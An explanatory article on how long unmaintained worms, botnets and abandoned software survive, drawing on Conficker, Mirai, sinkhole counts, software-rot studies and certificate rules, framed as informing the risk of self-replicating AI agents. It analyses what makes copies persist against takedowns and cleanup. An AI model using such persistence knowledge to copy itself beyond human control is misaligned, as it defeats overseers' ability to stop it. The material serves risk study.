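# How Long Unmaintained Autonomous Programs Survive, and What That Implies for Self-Replicating AI

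## What it means for an unattended program to survive

An unmaintained program is one that still runs although nobody updates, pays for or directs it. Many stop within weeks or months. A few have run for years, and some of those kept spreading to new machines after the people behind them had lost interest or access. Most of the measurements relevant to what stops these programs, and how soon, come from computer security. The question also matters for self-replicating AI agents, which are AI systems that set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help.

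Security researchers have the best records because they have strong reasons to count the programs they fight. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from an operator, and a control server is the machine or internet address from which they fetch those orders. *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do* (Kemmerer, 2013) calls the program on each machine a bot. A worm can build a botnet as it spreads, so the same program often goes by both names.

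Defenders may respond with a takedown, a coordinated seizure or blocking of a botnet's servers, domains or accounts. They often also set up a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the traffic infected machines send to their old control server. The sinkhole logs the time and internet address of each connection, so defenders can use it to measure the botnet as well as block its control traffic, but it does not remove the program from the infected machines.

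### Copy, population and tool

An unattended program can be "still alive" in several senses. A single copy may keep running on one machine. The population may persist, with copies existing somewhere even if the early ones are gone. Or the program may still be able to do the job its makers built it for.

A population of programs can survive much longer than its individual copies. One example is Mirai, a botnet of household devices such as cameras and routers. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that most Mirai infections last only a few hours. But the botnet as a whole lasted long enough to be measured over 28-day windows in 2018, because new infections replaced the old ones.

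Conficker shows that a program can survive on many machines without remaining a working tool for its author. The worm appeared in November 2008 and spread among Windows computers that lacked a security fix Microsoft had released about four weeks earlier. Infected machines looked for new instructions at a list of internet domain names that changed every day. Software companies, academics and the bodies that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked those names before the worm's author could use them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 members, nearly all of whom thought the group had kept the author from controlling the botnet. They were judging their own work, but they readily acknowledged their biggest failure, that millions of computers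 stayed infected. The title of Chapman (2011), *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, describes both outcomes.

Even this case isn't clear-cut, because before the blocking was complete, the author moved nearly a million machines to a later version, Conficker C, which could also pass updates directly between infected computers. In April 2009 somebody used that route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. The Conficker C machines were therefore still usable even as their number shrank, while the larger population on older versions was stable in number but almost useless to the author.

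A program can also regain function after losing it. The Rendon Group recounts how Srizbi, a large spam botnet, lost its control servers in late 2008. The security firm FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks by registering the domain names that the infected machines would try next. When money for registrations ran short, the operators regained control of the copies that were still running.

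### What ends a program

The causes fall under four heads.

- **Changed surroundings.** The program stays the same while the operating system, the network services or the file formats around it change, until something it depends on is gone. The usual name for this is software rot.
- **Lost machines.** Owners clean, replace, switch off or scrap the computers on which the copies run.
- **Lost control.** Defenders seize the servers, a domain lapses, or the police arrest the operator, and nobody can reach the copies any more.
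- **Lost money.** The bill for a server, a domain or a paid service goes unpaid and the supplier cuts it off.

Loss of control, loss of machines, unpaid bills and software rot do different kinds of damage. A takedown can make a botnet useless to its operators in a day while leaving every copy running. Losing machines removes copies a few at a time, and the population shrinks only if new infections don't replace them. An unpaid bill ends a program on a rented server but doesn't affect a worm on other people's computers. Software rot can stop the most copies at once, because identical copies have the same dependencies.

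### Decay and persistence

For a program that has stopped spreading, the simplest description is steady decay:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/h)

N0 is the number of infected machines at the start, N(t) is the number after time t, and h is the half-life, the time it takes that number to halve. If N0 is 80,000 and h is six months, 40,000 infected machines remain after six months, 20,000 after a year, and about 78 after five years. The removal rate, the share of running copies lost per unit of time from any cause, is about 11% a month in this example.

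A few copies can survive much longer than the half-life, h. With N0 copies at the start, the expected number of survivors falls to one after h × log2(N0), which here is a little over eight years. Starting with ten times as many machines would add only about 20 months. The formula assumes that every copy runs the same risk in every month, which may not be true of real populations. If attentive owners clean their machines first, the neglected ones remain and the half-life lengthens. If a change in the surroundings breaks all copies together, the population falls to zero at once instead of declining gradually.

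A program that still spreads persists only if it makes new copies at least as fast as existing ones are removed. If each copy produces an average of b new copies a month, and a fraction r of copies is removed each month, a population of N becomes N × (1 + b − r) the next month, so it persists only if b ≥ r. For example, if 10% of 1,000 copies are removed in a month and 120 new ones are made, the population grows to 1,020. If only 80 are made, it falls to 980, and at that pace it halves in about 34 months, compared with about six and a half months if the program doesn't spread at all. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether a slow decline means that machines are rarely cleaned, or that they are cleaned quite often and the program is still replacing most of its losses.

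No program grows forever, because it runs out of machines to infect. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani describe the standard model, which computer scientists borrowed from the study of disease, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*. Healthy machines become infected, and cured machines can be infected again. Let λ be the rate of infection across a contact divided by the rate of cure, and let each machine have k contacts. If λ is below the threshold 1/k, the infection dies out exponentially fast. If λ is above it, the infected share of machines settles at (λ − 1/k)/λ. With ten contacts per machine, the threshold is 0.1, and a λ of 0.2 leaves half of all machines infected.

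Real viruses did not behave this way. Those that lasted typically infected one computer in 1,000 or fewer. The model produces a level that low only if λ exceeds the threshold by about a tenth of one percent, and it is hard to believe that so many viruses did so by chance. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that the model was wrong about the contacts between computers. On the internet, a few machines have vastly more connections than the average, and in a large enough network of that kind the threshold disappears, so even a slow-spreading virus can persist at a very low level.

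This would explain how a program can be both rare and durable. But the model assumes that a cured machine can catch the same infection again, which describes careless users better than computers with a permanent fix. The threshold also vanishes completely only in an infinitely large network, and in a finite one, a run of chance losses eventually removes the last copy.

### Why the counts mislead

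Calculating any of these quantities requires N, but nobody can inspect every machine, so researchers mostly count internet addresses. Providers give many customers a new address from time to time, so one computer can be counted several times. Shared addresses cause the opposite error, since an office with one public address looks like one machine however many of its computers carry the worm. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* explained that the Working Group's own figure could be wrong in either direction for these reasons. F-Secure, a security company that was logging over 350,000 Conficker addresses a day, had the same difficulty because the worm's calls carried no identifier to distinguish one machine from another.

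*A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran of the research institute SRI International, shows how large the first error can be. The researchers registered some of the domain names that infected machines were going to contact and logged the connections in December 2008 and January 2009. By late January they had seen 4.7 million addresses with Conficker A, the first version of the worm, and 6.7 million with Conficker B, the second. They estimated that the active populations in early February were far smaller, under 1 million for A and under 3 million for B.

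Conficker A connected from about 500,000 addresses each day, and that number held steady while the running total of addresses grew by around 100,000 a day. If all of those additions had been new infections, the daily count should have grown too, unless owners were cleaning just as many machines every day. Porras and colleagues suspected that a significant part of the growth came from machines changing addresses, and they took the three-day total, about 1 million, as a reasonable upper bound on the number of infected machines.

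A running total cannot fall, which is a worse defect than inflation for studying survival. A worm's cumulative count would still go up even if the worm were dying out.

Böck and colleagues measured how much counting addresses inflates the number of machines, using a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. Each device has a permanent identity, so the true number was known. The address count was 1.14 times the true number over a day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. They correct for this using what is known about how each provider changes addresses. If a provider changes them every 24 hours, seven addresses in a week probably belong to one machine.

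The same example shows an important weakness in the method, which Böck and colleagues acknowledge. Seven machines that each stayed infected for one day would leave the same seven addresses, and the method would count them as one machine. An address log therefore can't always distinguish one long-lived copy from a string of short-lived ones. Böck and colleagues offer no correction for machines behind a shared address, and they know of none that would work without an identifier for each machine.

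A count of infected machines also depends on where it is taken. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, compared two records of Conficker from 25 January 2009. A sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses. The telescope, a large block of nearly unused addresses where stray and hostile traffic stands out, picked up 1.27 million that were scanning for victims. Only 580,722 appeared in both. Some of the mismatch was traffic from other programs, and some came from filters and proxies on the network path, but Aben thought the number of infected machines missing from both lists could be significant.

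Published totals also differ for simpler reasons, such as counting different sets of machines. *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* (Prince, 2009) reported that in April 2009 Kaspersky Lab found 200,652 addresses in the worm's peer-to-peer network during one day, while the Working Group's figure was 3.6 million and some vendors' figures had reached 9 million. Kaspersky had counted only the machines that took part in that network, so its figure did not really contradict the Working Group's. By the end of the year, The Rendon Group could narrow its estimate for the two older versions only to between 5 and 13 million computers, behind roughly 6 million addresses. A study by the European Union's network security agency, covered in eWEEK's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses*, also found that botnet figures were inaccurate and that there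 were strong incentives to exaggerate them.

Counting errors affect half-lives less than totals. If a method always doubles the true number, it doubles both N0 and N(t), so the half-life is unchanged. This holds only while the method, the observation window and the providers' habits stay the same. Daily counts from one sinkhole are therefore better evidence of decline than two headline figures from different sources, even if none of the daily counts is right.

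### The programs nobody recorded

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. If 990 of 1,000 abandoned programs fail within a month and the other ten run for a decade, someone who looks for abandoned programs in the ninth year will find only those ten. Because the 990 left nothing to find, that person may conclude that abandoned software is very durable.

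One data set partly corrects this because it follows programs from their first appearance. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used prevalence tables that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* published between February 1996 and March 2000 to calculate what share of 814 computer viruses was still circulating at each age. The share dropped sharply in the first two months, and only a small percentage of the viruses ever caused a significant outbreak. Those that survived the early drop declined exponentially and much more slowly, with a half-life of about ten months for viruses that infected documents or the start-up area of a disk, and about five months for those that infected program files. These half-lives apply to whole virus strains, each counted as alive while any of its copies are still turning up, and do not directly measure how long one machine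 stays infected. Antivirus software could usually deal with a new virus within days or weeks of the first report. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that persistence depended more on whether people took precautions than on whether a cure existed.

The sample is still skewed in both directions. It includes only viruses that appeared and vanished within the 50 months, so it omits the hardiest ones, which were still circulating in March 2000. It also omits viruses that nobody reported, which presumably failed fastest.

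Conficker is at the far end of this range. Porras and colleagues had seen no worm so dominant since Sasser in 2004, and so many people built sinkholes for it and kept the logs because of its size. Its record is good evidence of how long an unattended program can last, but the steep early drop among the 814 viruses is a better guide to how long one usually lasts. Even that sample includes only viruses that had spread far enough for someone to report them.

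## How software stops working when nobody updates it

Software rot happens because most programs depend on other software that people keep changing, including an operating system, libraries (ready-made code that other people write and publish) and often services elsewhere on the internet. The program itself doesn't wear out the way machinery does. If nobody alters its file, the file will contain the same instructions after ten years, and a computer in the same state will carry them out in the same way.

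The computer scientist Meir Lehman gave the idea its classic form in the 1970s, after studying how IBM's large operating system grew. According to his first law of software evolution, a program used in the real world becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Lehman exempted programs that solve a fixed, fully specified problem, such as a mathematical calculation. He was thinking largely of users' changing needs, which make a program less useful without stopping it. Software rot is the more severe case, in which the program no longer runs or no longer does its job.

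### One program, left alone

Suppose a small program runs on a rented server. Every night it logs in to an online weather service, downloads the forecast, adds figures from a few other websites and publishes the result on its own web page. Its owner leaves, but the bills are still charged to a forgotten bank card. The events that follow are in a plausible order, but their timing varies a lot between programs.

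The login credential probably fails first. Many online services issue access keys that expire after a fixed period, from an hour to a year or more, and some keys need a person to renew them. After the key expires, the program may still run every night and republish the last forecast it downloaded.

The website's security certificate comes next. This signed file lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, and it always expires. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of that issuer's certificates last 90 days. Unless the owner set up automatic renewal, visitors then see a security warning instead of the forecast.

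Over the following months and years, other people's services change. The weather service may replace its interface (the fixed format in which programs request and receive data) and switch off the old one. One of the other websites may move a page or close. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) notes that online interfaces are part of the environment research code depends on, and that this environment can change.

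The libraries have caused no trouble so far because the program still uses the copies its owner installed. They can cause trouble when the program has to be set up again, for instance because the hosting company retires the old machine or stops supporting its operating system. By then the old versions may no longer be available, and the new ones may behave differently.

*Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026) describes a program written for a 2021 competition that sorted records into seven classes, numbered 1 to 7. It worked at the time and scored 0.87511. Later versions of XGBoost, the library it used for sorting, accept only class numbers that start from 0, so the same code with the same data now stops with an error.

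Operating systems drop old features too. For *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), Nanni, Malka and colleagues recreated the machines that had produced Android apps, some of them from 2018. The current build software would not run on the oldest system, which came with Python 2, an outdated version of the programming language. They also had to fetch parts of two retired systems from an archive and work around expired certificates.

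### Trying to start old software again

Nearly all the measurements concern this last stage, a fresh start on a new machine. The most informative ones begin with software known to have worked before, so a failure means that something has changed.

*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) tested whether old builds still work in Docker, a widely used tool that packs a program and the software it needs into a single file called an image. Each image is built from a recipe called a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for making it. The researchers collected 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023 and followed the same recipes again less than two years later. Only 3,836, or 72%, still worked. If recipes fail at a steady rate, half of them would stop working in about four years, though one re-test can't show whether the rate is steady.

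Even when a rebuild succeeded, the software in it had usually changed. Malka and colleagues could compare 1,096 pairs of old and new images, and in only 70 pairs did every package have the same version. Recipes from Docker's official collection failed less often, and 106 of 121 still worked, so careful writing seems to slow the decay but not stop it.

Android apps have lasted somewhat longer. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions published between September 2018 and February 2026. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, had once rebuilt all of them exactly. The researchers succeeded with 83.7%. Missing libraries and other components caused about 76% of the failures, and in another 10% the app's own source code was no longer available. Older versions generally failed more often. The success rate is generous because the researchers recreated the original operating systems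 and fixed some cases by hand, which an ordinary user would not do.

The loss was much greater in a sample from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software for crashes. For *RELAY*, a project on automated repair, Nourry and Higo (2026) tried to rebuild 14,159 old versions that had built successfully when the service tested them, and 69.7% failed. Some of the failures came from the researchers' own computing infrastructure. Of 2,451 cases they later worked on, 11.7% built on another attempt without repair. The 69.7% figure therefore overstates permanent decay by an unknown amount.

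Nourry and Higo also found that the failures were concentrated. They sorted 4,513 failed cases by their first error, and the ten largest groups covered 30.6% of them. One retired download site can break many unrelated programs. Older cases were no harder to repair than newer ones from the same project. This doesn't contradict the age trend among Android apps, because Nourry and Higo compared only cases that had already failed.

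Jin and colleagues applied a stricter test to 12,106 notebooks, documents that combine code with text and results, from the data-science competition site Kaggle. Each had run there and earned a score. The researchers reran them with current software and counted a notebook as reproducible if its new score was close enough to the old one. About 43% still produced a results file, but only 26% passed. Which figure to use depends on whether the program must give a particular answer or only still do something.

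### Failures that are not decay

Two earlier studies are often cited as evidence of software rot, but they also measure something else. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 9,000 files written in R, a language for statistics, that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse archive between 2010 and 2020. It ran each file on a clean machine with three versions of R and counted the file as a success if any version worked. 74% of the files crashed on the first attempt, and 56% still crashed after an automatic clean-up.

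That clean-up made only simple corrections, such as removing file locations that existed only on the author's computer and installing required libraries. A program that reads from a folder on its author's desktop would have failed on anyone else's machine even on the day of publication. Trisovic and colleagues also excluded files that ran out of time, which were half of all files in the run without clean-up. They found no significant relationship between the version of R and the year of publication, and code from the journals with the strictest sharing rules ran most often. These results suggest that careless preparation explains much of the failure rate.

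The same problem affects the best-known study of notebooks. Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million of them from the code-sharing site GitHub and reported in 2019 that they had tried to re-run about 864,000, of which 24% ran to the end. Missing libraries were a common cause of failure, but so was the order of execution, which can make a notebook fail even when nothing outside it has changed. A notebook's author can run its blocks of code in any order and leave no clear record of it. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) recounts that Pimentel and colleagues later tried other orders, and the share of notebooks that reproduced the original results rose from 4.90% to 15.04%.

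In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile and got a working image from 56% of them. This is lower than the 72% that Malka and colleagues found, but some of the Dockerfiles may never have worked.

Even the best of these rates are only indirect evidence about programs that are already running. A failed rebuild doesn't affect a running copy that has all its libraries in place. If 28% of recipes have stopped working, programs already made from them can keep running, but a program that loses its machine is less likely to come back unless somebody kept a complete copy. A rebuild can also succeed for a program that has been useless for months because its access key expired, and none of these studies would detect this.

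### Dead addresses

Link decay affects any program that fetches something from a fixed address. For the Pew Research Center report *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled almost a million web pages that an internet archive had recorded between 2013 and 2023. In October 2023, 25% of them were gone. 16% of the sampled pages had disappeared from sites that otherwise still worked, and the other 9% were on domains that had stopped working entirely, which can allow somebody else to take over the domain.

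About 38% of pages from 2013 had disappeared, compared with 22% from 2021 and 8% from 2023 itself. These losses don't fit a constant half-life, since they correspond to a half-life of about seven years for the 2021 pages and about 15 for the 2013 pages. Pages that survive their first years are apparently more durable, like the computer viruses that outlived their first two months, although pages from different years may also differ in other ways.

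The Pew figures probably understate how many pages become unusable to programs. Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine definite errors or did not respond properly, and they deliberately did not count pages whose content had changed. A human reader can usually cope with a redesigned page, but a program that reads the temperature from the third column of a table may fail if the table changes.

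### Certificates that expire sooner

Most of these changes have no timetable, but certificate expiry does. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules. In April 2025 its members voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a public web certificate from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* lists the steps of the reduction.

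| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Renewals needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | about 1 |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | about 2 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | about 4 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | about 8 |

The first version of the CA/Browser Forum's rules let a website's certificate last five years, so a site owner could install one and ignore it for that long. The Forum has since shortened the limit, mainly because a certificate records facts that were true when it was issued, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or that the wrong person has the key. Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably, but their checks for whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate are unreliable.

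Some issuers are shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the limits require. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces a default of 64 days from February 10, 2027, and the issuer plans to reach 45 days in February 2028. Let's Encrypt says it will also cut the time it relies on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain from 30 days to seven hours. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) says the lifetime of certificates from the university's supplier will drop to 90 days at the end of 2026.

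An abandoned site with manual renewal could previously have kept a valid certificate for up to 398 days after its owner's last visit. From 2029 the limit will be 47 days. heise online's *Web PKI* expects most administrators who use Let's Encrypt to notice little, because their software already renews certificates automatically. An unattended site with automatic renewal could keep renewing for years, but it depends on an additional program that has to succeed about eight times a year. If that program breaks, the site has weeks left instead of months. The rule covers only servers that the public reaches over the internet, so a program that never presents its own certificate doesn't have this deadline.

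### Programs that keep their surroundings

A program whose surroundings stay the same can last far longer. In 2015 the Michigan television station WOOD-TV reported that a Commodore Amiga, a home computer from the 1980s, was still controlling the heating and air conditioning in 19 schools in Grand Rapids. It needed no outside online service, certificate or library. The man who had written the program as a student still helped when something went wrong, so it was not strictly unmaintained. Such cases show that a program can last this long, but because of survivorship bias they do not show how often this happens.

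Better evidence comes from Nix, a system that records the exact version of everything a program needs. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports more than 700,000 builds from 17 snapshots of the Nix collection, dated 2017 to 2023. In 2024 the researchers could still rebuild between 99.68% and 99.95% of the packages in each snapshot. Almost all the packages in the oldest snapshot could be rebuilt after about seven years, whereas 28% of the Docker recipes could no longer be built after less than two.

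The Nix researchers, by contrast, took the old software environment, including the source code, from a store the project had kept. Their result shows that age by itself does little harm to software, but Nix packages still depend on somebody maintaining that store.

Two studies suggest that restoring a program's old environment helps only when the restoration is nearly complete, though they used different languages and measures of success. When Jin and colleagues tried to give the Kaggle notebooks the library versions of their time, the share that reproduced fell from 26% to 12%. Kaggle no longer offered its older images, so the researchers had to guess each notebook's Python version from its date and code, and they chose versions only for the libraries it used directly. *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* (2026) reports the opposite effect for programs in PHP, a language common on web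 servers. In that study, the researchers kept the PHP version fixed and chose every library by date, including those that other libraries needed, and 7.1 percentage points more of the programs passed their tests.

Even a self-contained program runs on hardware that eventually fails, and some programs also have a built-in deadline. Many older ones store the time as a count of seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit integer, which will overflow in January 2038.

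### How dependencies add up

These results fit a simple rule: the rate of decay depends on how many outside things a program relies on and how fast each of them changes. Suppose that a program needs all of its dependencies, that they fail independently, and that each has a constant half-life. The half-life of the whole program, H, is then given by

1/H = 1/h1 + 1/h2 + … + 1/hn

where h1 to hn are the half-lives of the n dependencies. If all of them have the same half-life h, this reduces to H = h/n. Ten dependencies that each have a half-life of 15 years give the program a half-life of a year and a half.

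The fastest-changing dependency matters most. If a program has nine dependencies with half-lives of 20 years each and one with a half-life of a year, the program's own half-life is about eight months. Removing all nine slow dependencies extends it only to a year, while removing the fast one extends it to more than two years. The number of libraries a program uses is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last if it also depends on an online service whose owner changes it every year.

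The Pew study shows the same accumulation on Wikipedia, where only 11% of reference links were dead but 54% of pages had at least one. An article is still readable with a dead link, and a well-written program may also work without one of its sources, so the formula applies only to the things a program can't work without.

Two of its assumptions often fail. Certificates and access keys expire on fixed dates, so a program cannot outlast the first one it needs that nobody renews, however stable everything else is. Dependencies also fail together, as the large groups of identical errors in the OSS-Fuzz sample show.

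## How a program loses the machines it runs on

A program that escapes software rot still needs a working computer, and if someone else owns that computer, the program's survival there depends on the owner. Restarting the machine removes any program that exists only in its working memory. Antivirus software can delete a copy from the disk, and reinstalling the operating system wipes nearly everything. Scrapping the computer destroys every program on it. The owner's internet provider can also send a warning or cut off the connection until the machine is clean.

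Restarting or cleaning a machine doesn't fix the weakness that let the program in, so the program can return if it is still spreading. Installing a security fix or replacing the computer usually removes that weakness for good. The number of running copies therefore depends on both how often owners clean their machines and how many of those machines stay clean.

### Conficker after its operators left

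The best long record of such losses comes from Conficker. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed logs from its sinkhole from February 2009 to September 2014 to find out why some countries cleaned up faster than others and whether national clean-up programmes helped.

An active botnet is a poor test of how fast an unmaintained program loses machines, because its operators keep adding machines and changing the program to avoid removal. Conficker's operators lost control of most of the botnet in early 2009 and later abandoned it, and Microsoft had already released its fixes by then. After that, changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected what owners did with them. The sinkhole's count was also unusually complete, since most infected machines contacted it about once a day. But the worm could still spread without its operators, so the decline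 in the count understates how often owners removed it.

Asghari and colleagues limited double counting by using the average number of different IP addresses per hour. German customers typically got a new address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep one for months, so a weekly count would have greatly overstated the number of infected computers in Germany. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but it still gives the right rate of decline if it misses about the same share each time. The researchers divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers and removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole server outages. They excluded India, where whole groups of customers seemed to share addresses, and Malaysia, where the figures fluctuated for months, which left 62 countries.

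For each country they fitted a curve in two parts:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) before the peak

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − tP)) from the peak onwards

In the first part, K is the level at which growth would flatten, r is the growth rate and t0 is the midpoint of the growth. In the second, tP is the time of the peak, H is the number of infections then, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The second part is the steady decay described earlier, with a half-life of ln 2 / γ. The researchers also tried the standard epidemic models, but in some countries different settings fitted the data equally well, which made the results impossible to interpret. Their own curve accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country.

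Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010. In the median country, the number of infected machines then fell by 37% a year (γ = 0.009), a half-life of about 18 months. The slowest countries lost about 23% a year and the fastest more than half. No single event explains the turning point. Microsoft released its fixes well before the peak, and the police made their arrests in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. Six years after it appeared, nearly a million machines were still infected.

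### What national programmes did, and what mattered more

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes against botnets. These typically collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and helped customers with removal. Finland had run a similar system since 2005. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that clean-up was faster in countries with such programmes, although they had expected it to be. The p-value was 0.54, so if the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

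The test could easily have missed a modest benefit because the group had so few countries. Timing may also have hidden one, since staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. The researchers ruled out another explanation, that the infected machines were in company or university networks the programmes didn't cover. In nearly all these countries, most of the infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers.

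The German and Dutch programmes said they had sent the Conficker data to those providers. The providers may not have acted on it, since a botnet without an operator looked harmless and helping customers costs money. Asghari and colleagues think this was a mistake, because a machine that still carries Conficker is open to other programs. They compared the sinkhole's Conficker logs with records of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet. Over six weeks, 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs. When they compared the records day by day, which reduces the confusion from changing addresses, the overlap was 6%. Both figures are high for two programs that each infected a small percentage of broadband customers.

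Other differences between countries explained much more of the worm's spread. At the peak, the infected share of broadband subscribers ranged from 0.01% to more than 1%, partly because countries differed in how many people used Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable versions. A country's level of digital development and its rate of unlicensed software use together explained 78% of the remaining variation. At equal levels of development, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries with low rates. Countries with low development had 2.2 times as many infections as those with high development. Users of unlicensed Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, so they miss both the fixes and Microsoft's automatic removal tool.

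The 78% applies only to the size of the peak. The researchers compared the speed of decline only with how fast XP and Vista were losing market share, and the correlation was weak (0.26). In many countries Conficker shrank more slowly than the use of those two systems. Replacing old computers should by itself have shrunk the botnet about as fast as the two systems lost market share, so the owners of infected machines were probably slower than average to upgrade. Reinfection among the remaining machines could also have contributed. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that other customers' machines were reinfected soon after cleaning.

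### A half-life from headline figures

Published totals give a rough check on the Delft result. SecurityWeek's *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?* reported that 4 million or more addresses a day contacted the worm's update servers. The article is undated but probably from spring 2011, since it says the Working Group's history came out "this January", which Chapman covered on 26 January 2011, and it places the alarm of early 2009 just over two years earlier. On 2 October 2015, DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* reported over 700,000 addresses.

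The two dates are about 4.5 years apart. The half-life is the elapsed time divided by the number of halvings:

h = 4.5 / log2(4,000,000 / 700,000) ≈ 4.5 / 2.5 ≈ 1.8 years

A half-life of 1.8 years means a loss of about 32% a year, a little slower than the Delft median of 37%. eWeek reported more than 7 million addresses on 28 October 2009, and the tenfold fall from that earlier count in just under six years implies the same half-life.

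The agreement is partly luck. According to the Delft curves, infections in a typical country did not peak until about the end of 2010, so a real fall from 7 million in 2009 to 4 million in early 2011 is unlikely. The two counts probably covered different periods or different versions of the worm. The difference in units matters even more, because SecurityWeek took 4 million addresses to mean about 2 million computers, while DomainTools treated its 700,000 addresses as 700,000 computers. If both computer counts were right, the half-life would be three years. The half-life was probably between one and a half and three years.

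Antivirus companies' figures don't help narrow the estimate of how many computers are infected. Trend Micro recorded 2,564,618 detections of Conficker in 2012, but antivirus software records a detection each time it finds the worm, so one computer can produce several and computers without the software produce none.

The most recent public estimate appears to be from July 2019, when Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, put the number of Windows systems the worm could still control at up to 500,000. With a half-life of 1.8 years, the 2015 count of 700,000 would have fallen to about 165,000 by then. If the two figures are comparable, the half-life after 2015 was nearly eight years, but 500,000 is an upper limit and so is weak evidence of the actual number. DomainTools had already noticed in 2015 that traffic from infected machines had more or less stopped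 falling, perhaps because most of the machines still infected were neglected.

### Mirai and the restart

Mirai lost machines much faster. It did not survive a restart, so anyone who unplugged an infected camera or router removed it without knowing.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the botnet's size from August 2016 to February 2017. Infected devices searched for new victims by contacting addresses at random, and their traffic had a recognisable pattern. The researchers monitored 4.7 million unused addresses and counted the devices searching at the start of each hour.

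Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The number of infected devices then fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016 and reached 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in home routers. By late February it had fallen to about 100,000. In three networks, the number fell by 80% to 98% between September and February, which suggests that the network operators intervened. Deutsche Telekom probably caused the drop after the November peak by fixing its customers' routers soon after the attack.

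A population of short infections can stay large if new ones keep arriving. In a steady state,

number infected = new infections per day × average length of an infection in days

If 250,000 devices are infected and the average infection lasts 12 hours, Mirai needs 500,000 new infections a day to stay the same size. Conficker needed very few because its infections lasted a long time.

The program can reinfect devices it has lost. If a device stays infected for a time L until someone restarts it, and then stays clean for a time C until the program finds it again, it is infected L / (L + C) of the time. If the owner restarts it every day and Mirai returns after 47 minutes, the device is infected about 97% of the time. Restarting it more often hardly helps unless the owner also removes the weakness.

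Unlike Conficker after 2009, Mirai had operators throughout this period. Its author released the source code on 30 September 2016, and competing operators then produced dozens of versions. Mirai also relied on its operators' servers to install it on each new device. If all those servers had gone offline, no device would have been reinfected, and the botnet would have steadily shrunk to nothing as devices restarted.

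### When the provider cuts off the connection

How long a Mirai infection lasts also depends on the customer's internet provider. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran an experiment with a European provider that had several million customers. The provider could move an infected customer's connection into quarantine, where only 41 websites worked, including those for security tools, webmail and online banking. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection.

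From November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to no notice for 14 days. They also followed business customers and customers of the provider's cheaper brand, who received no notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
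| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
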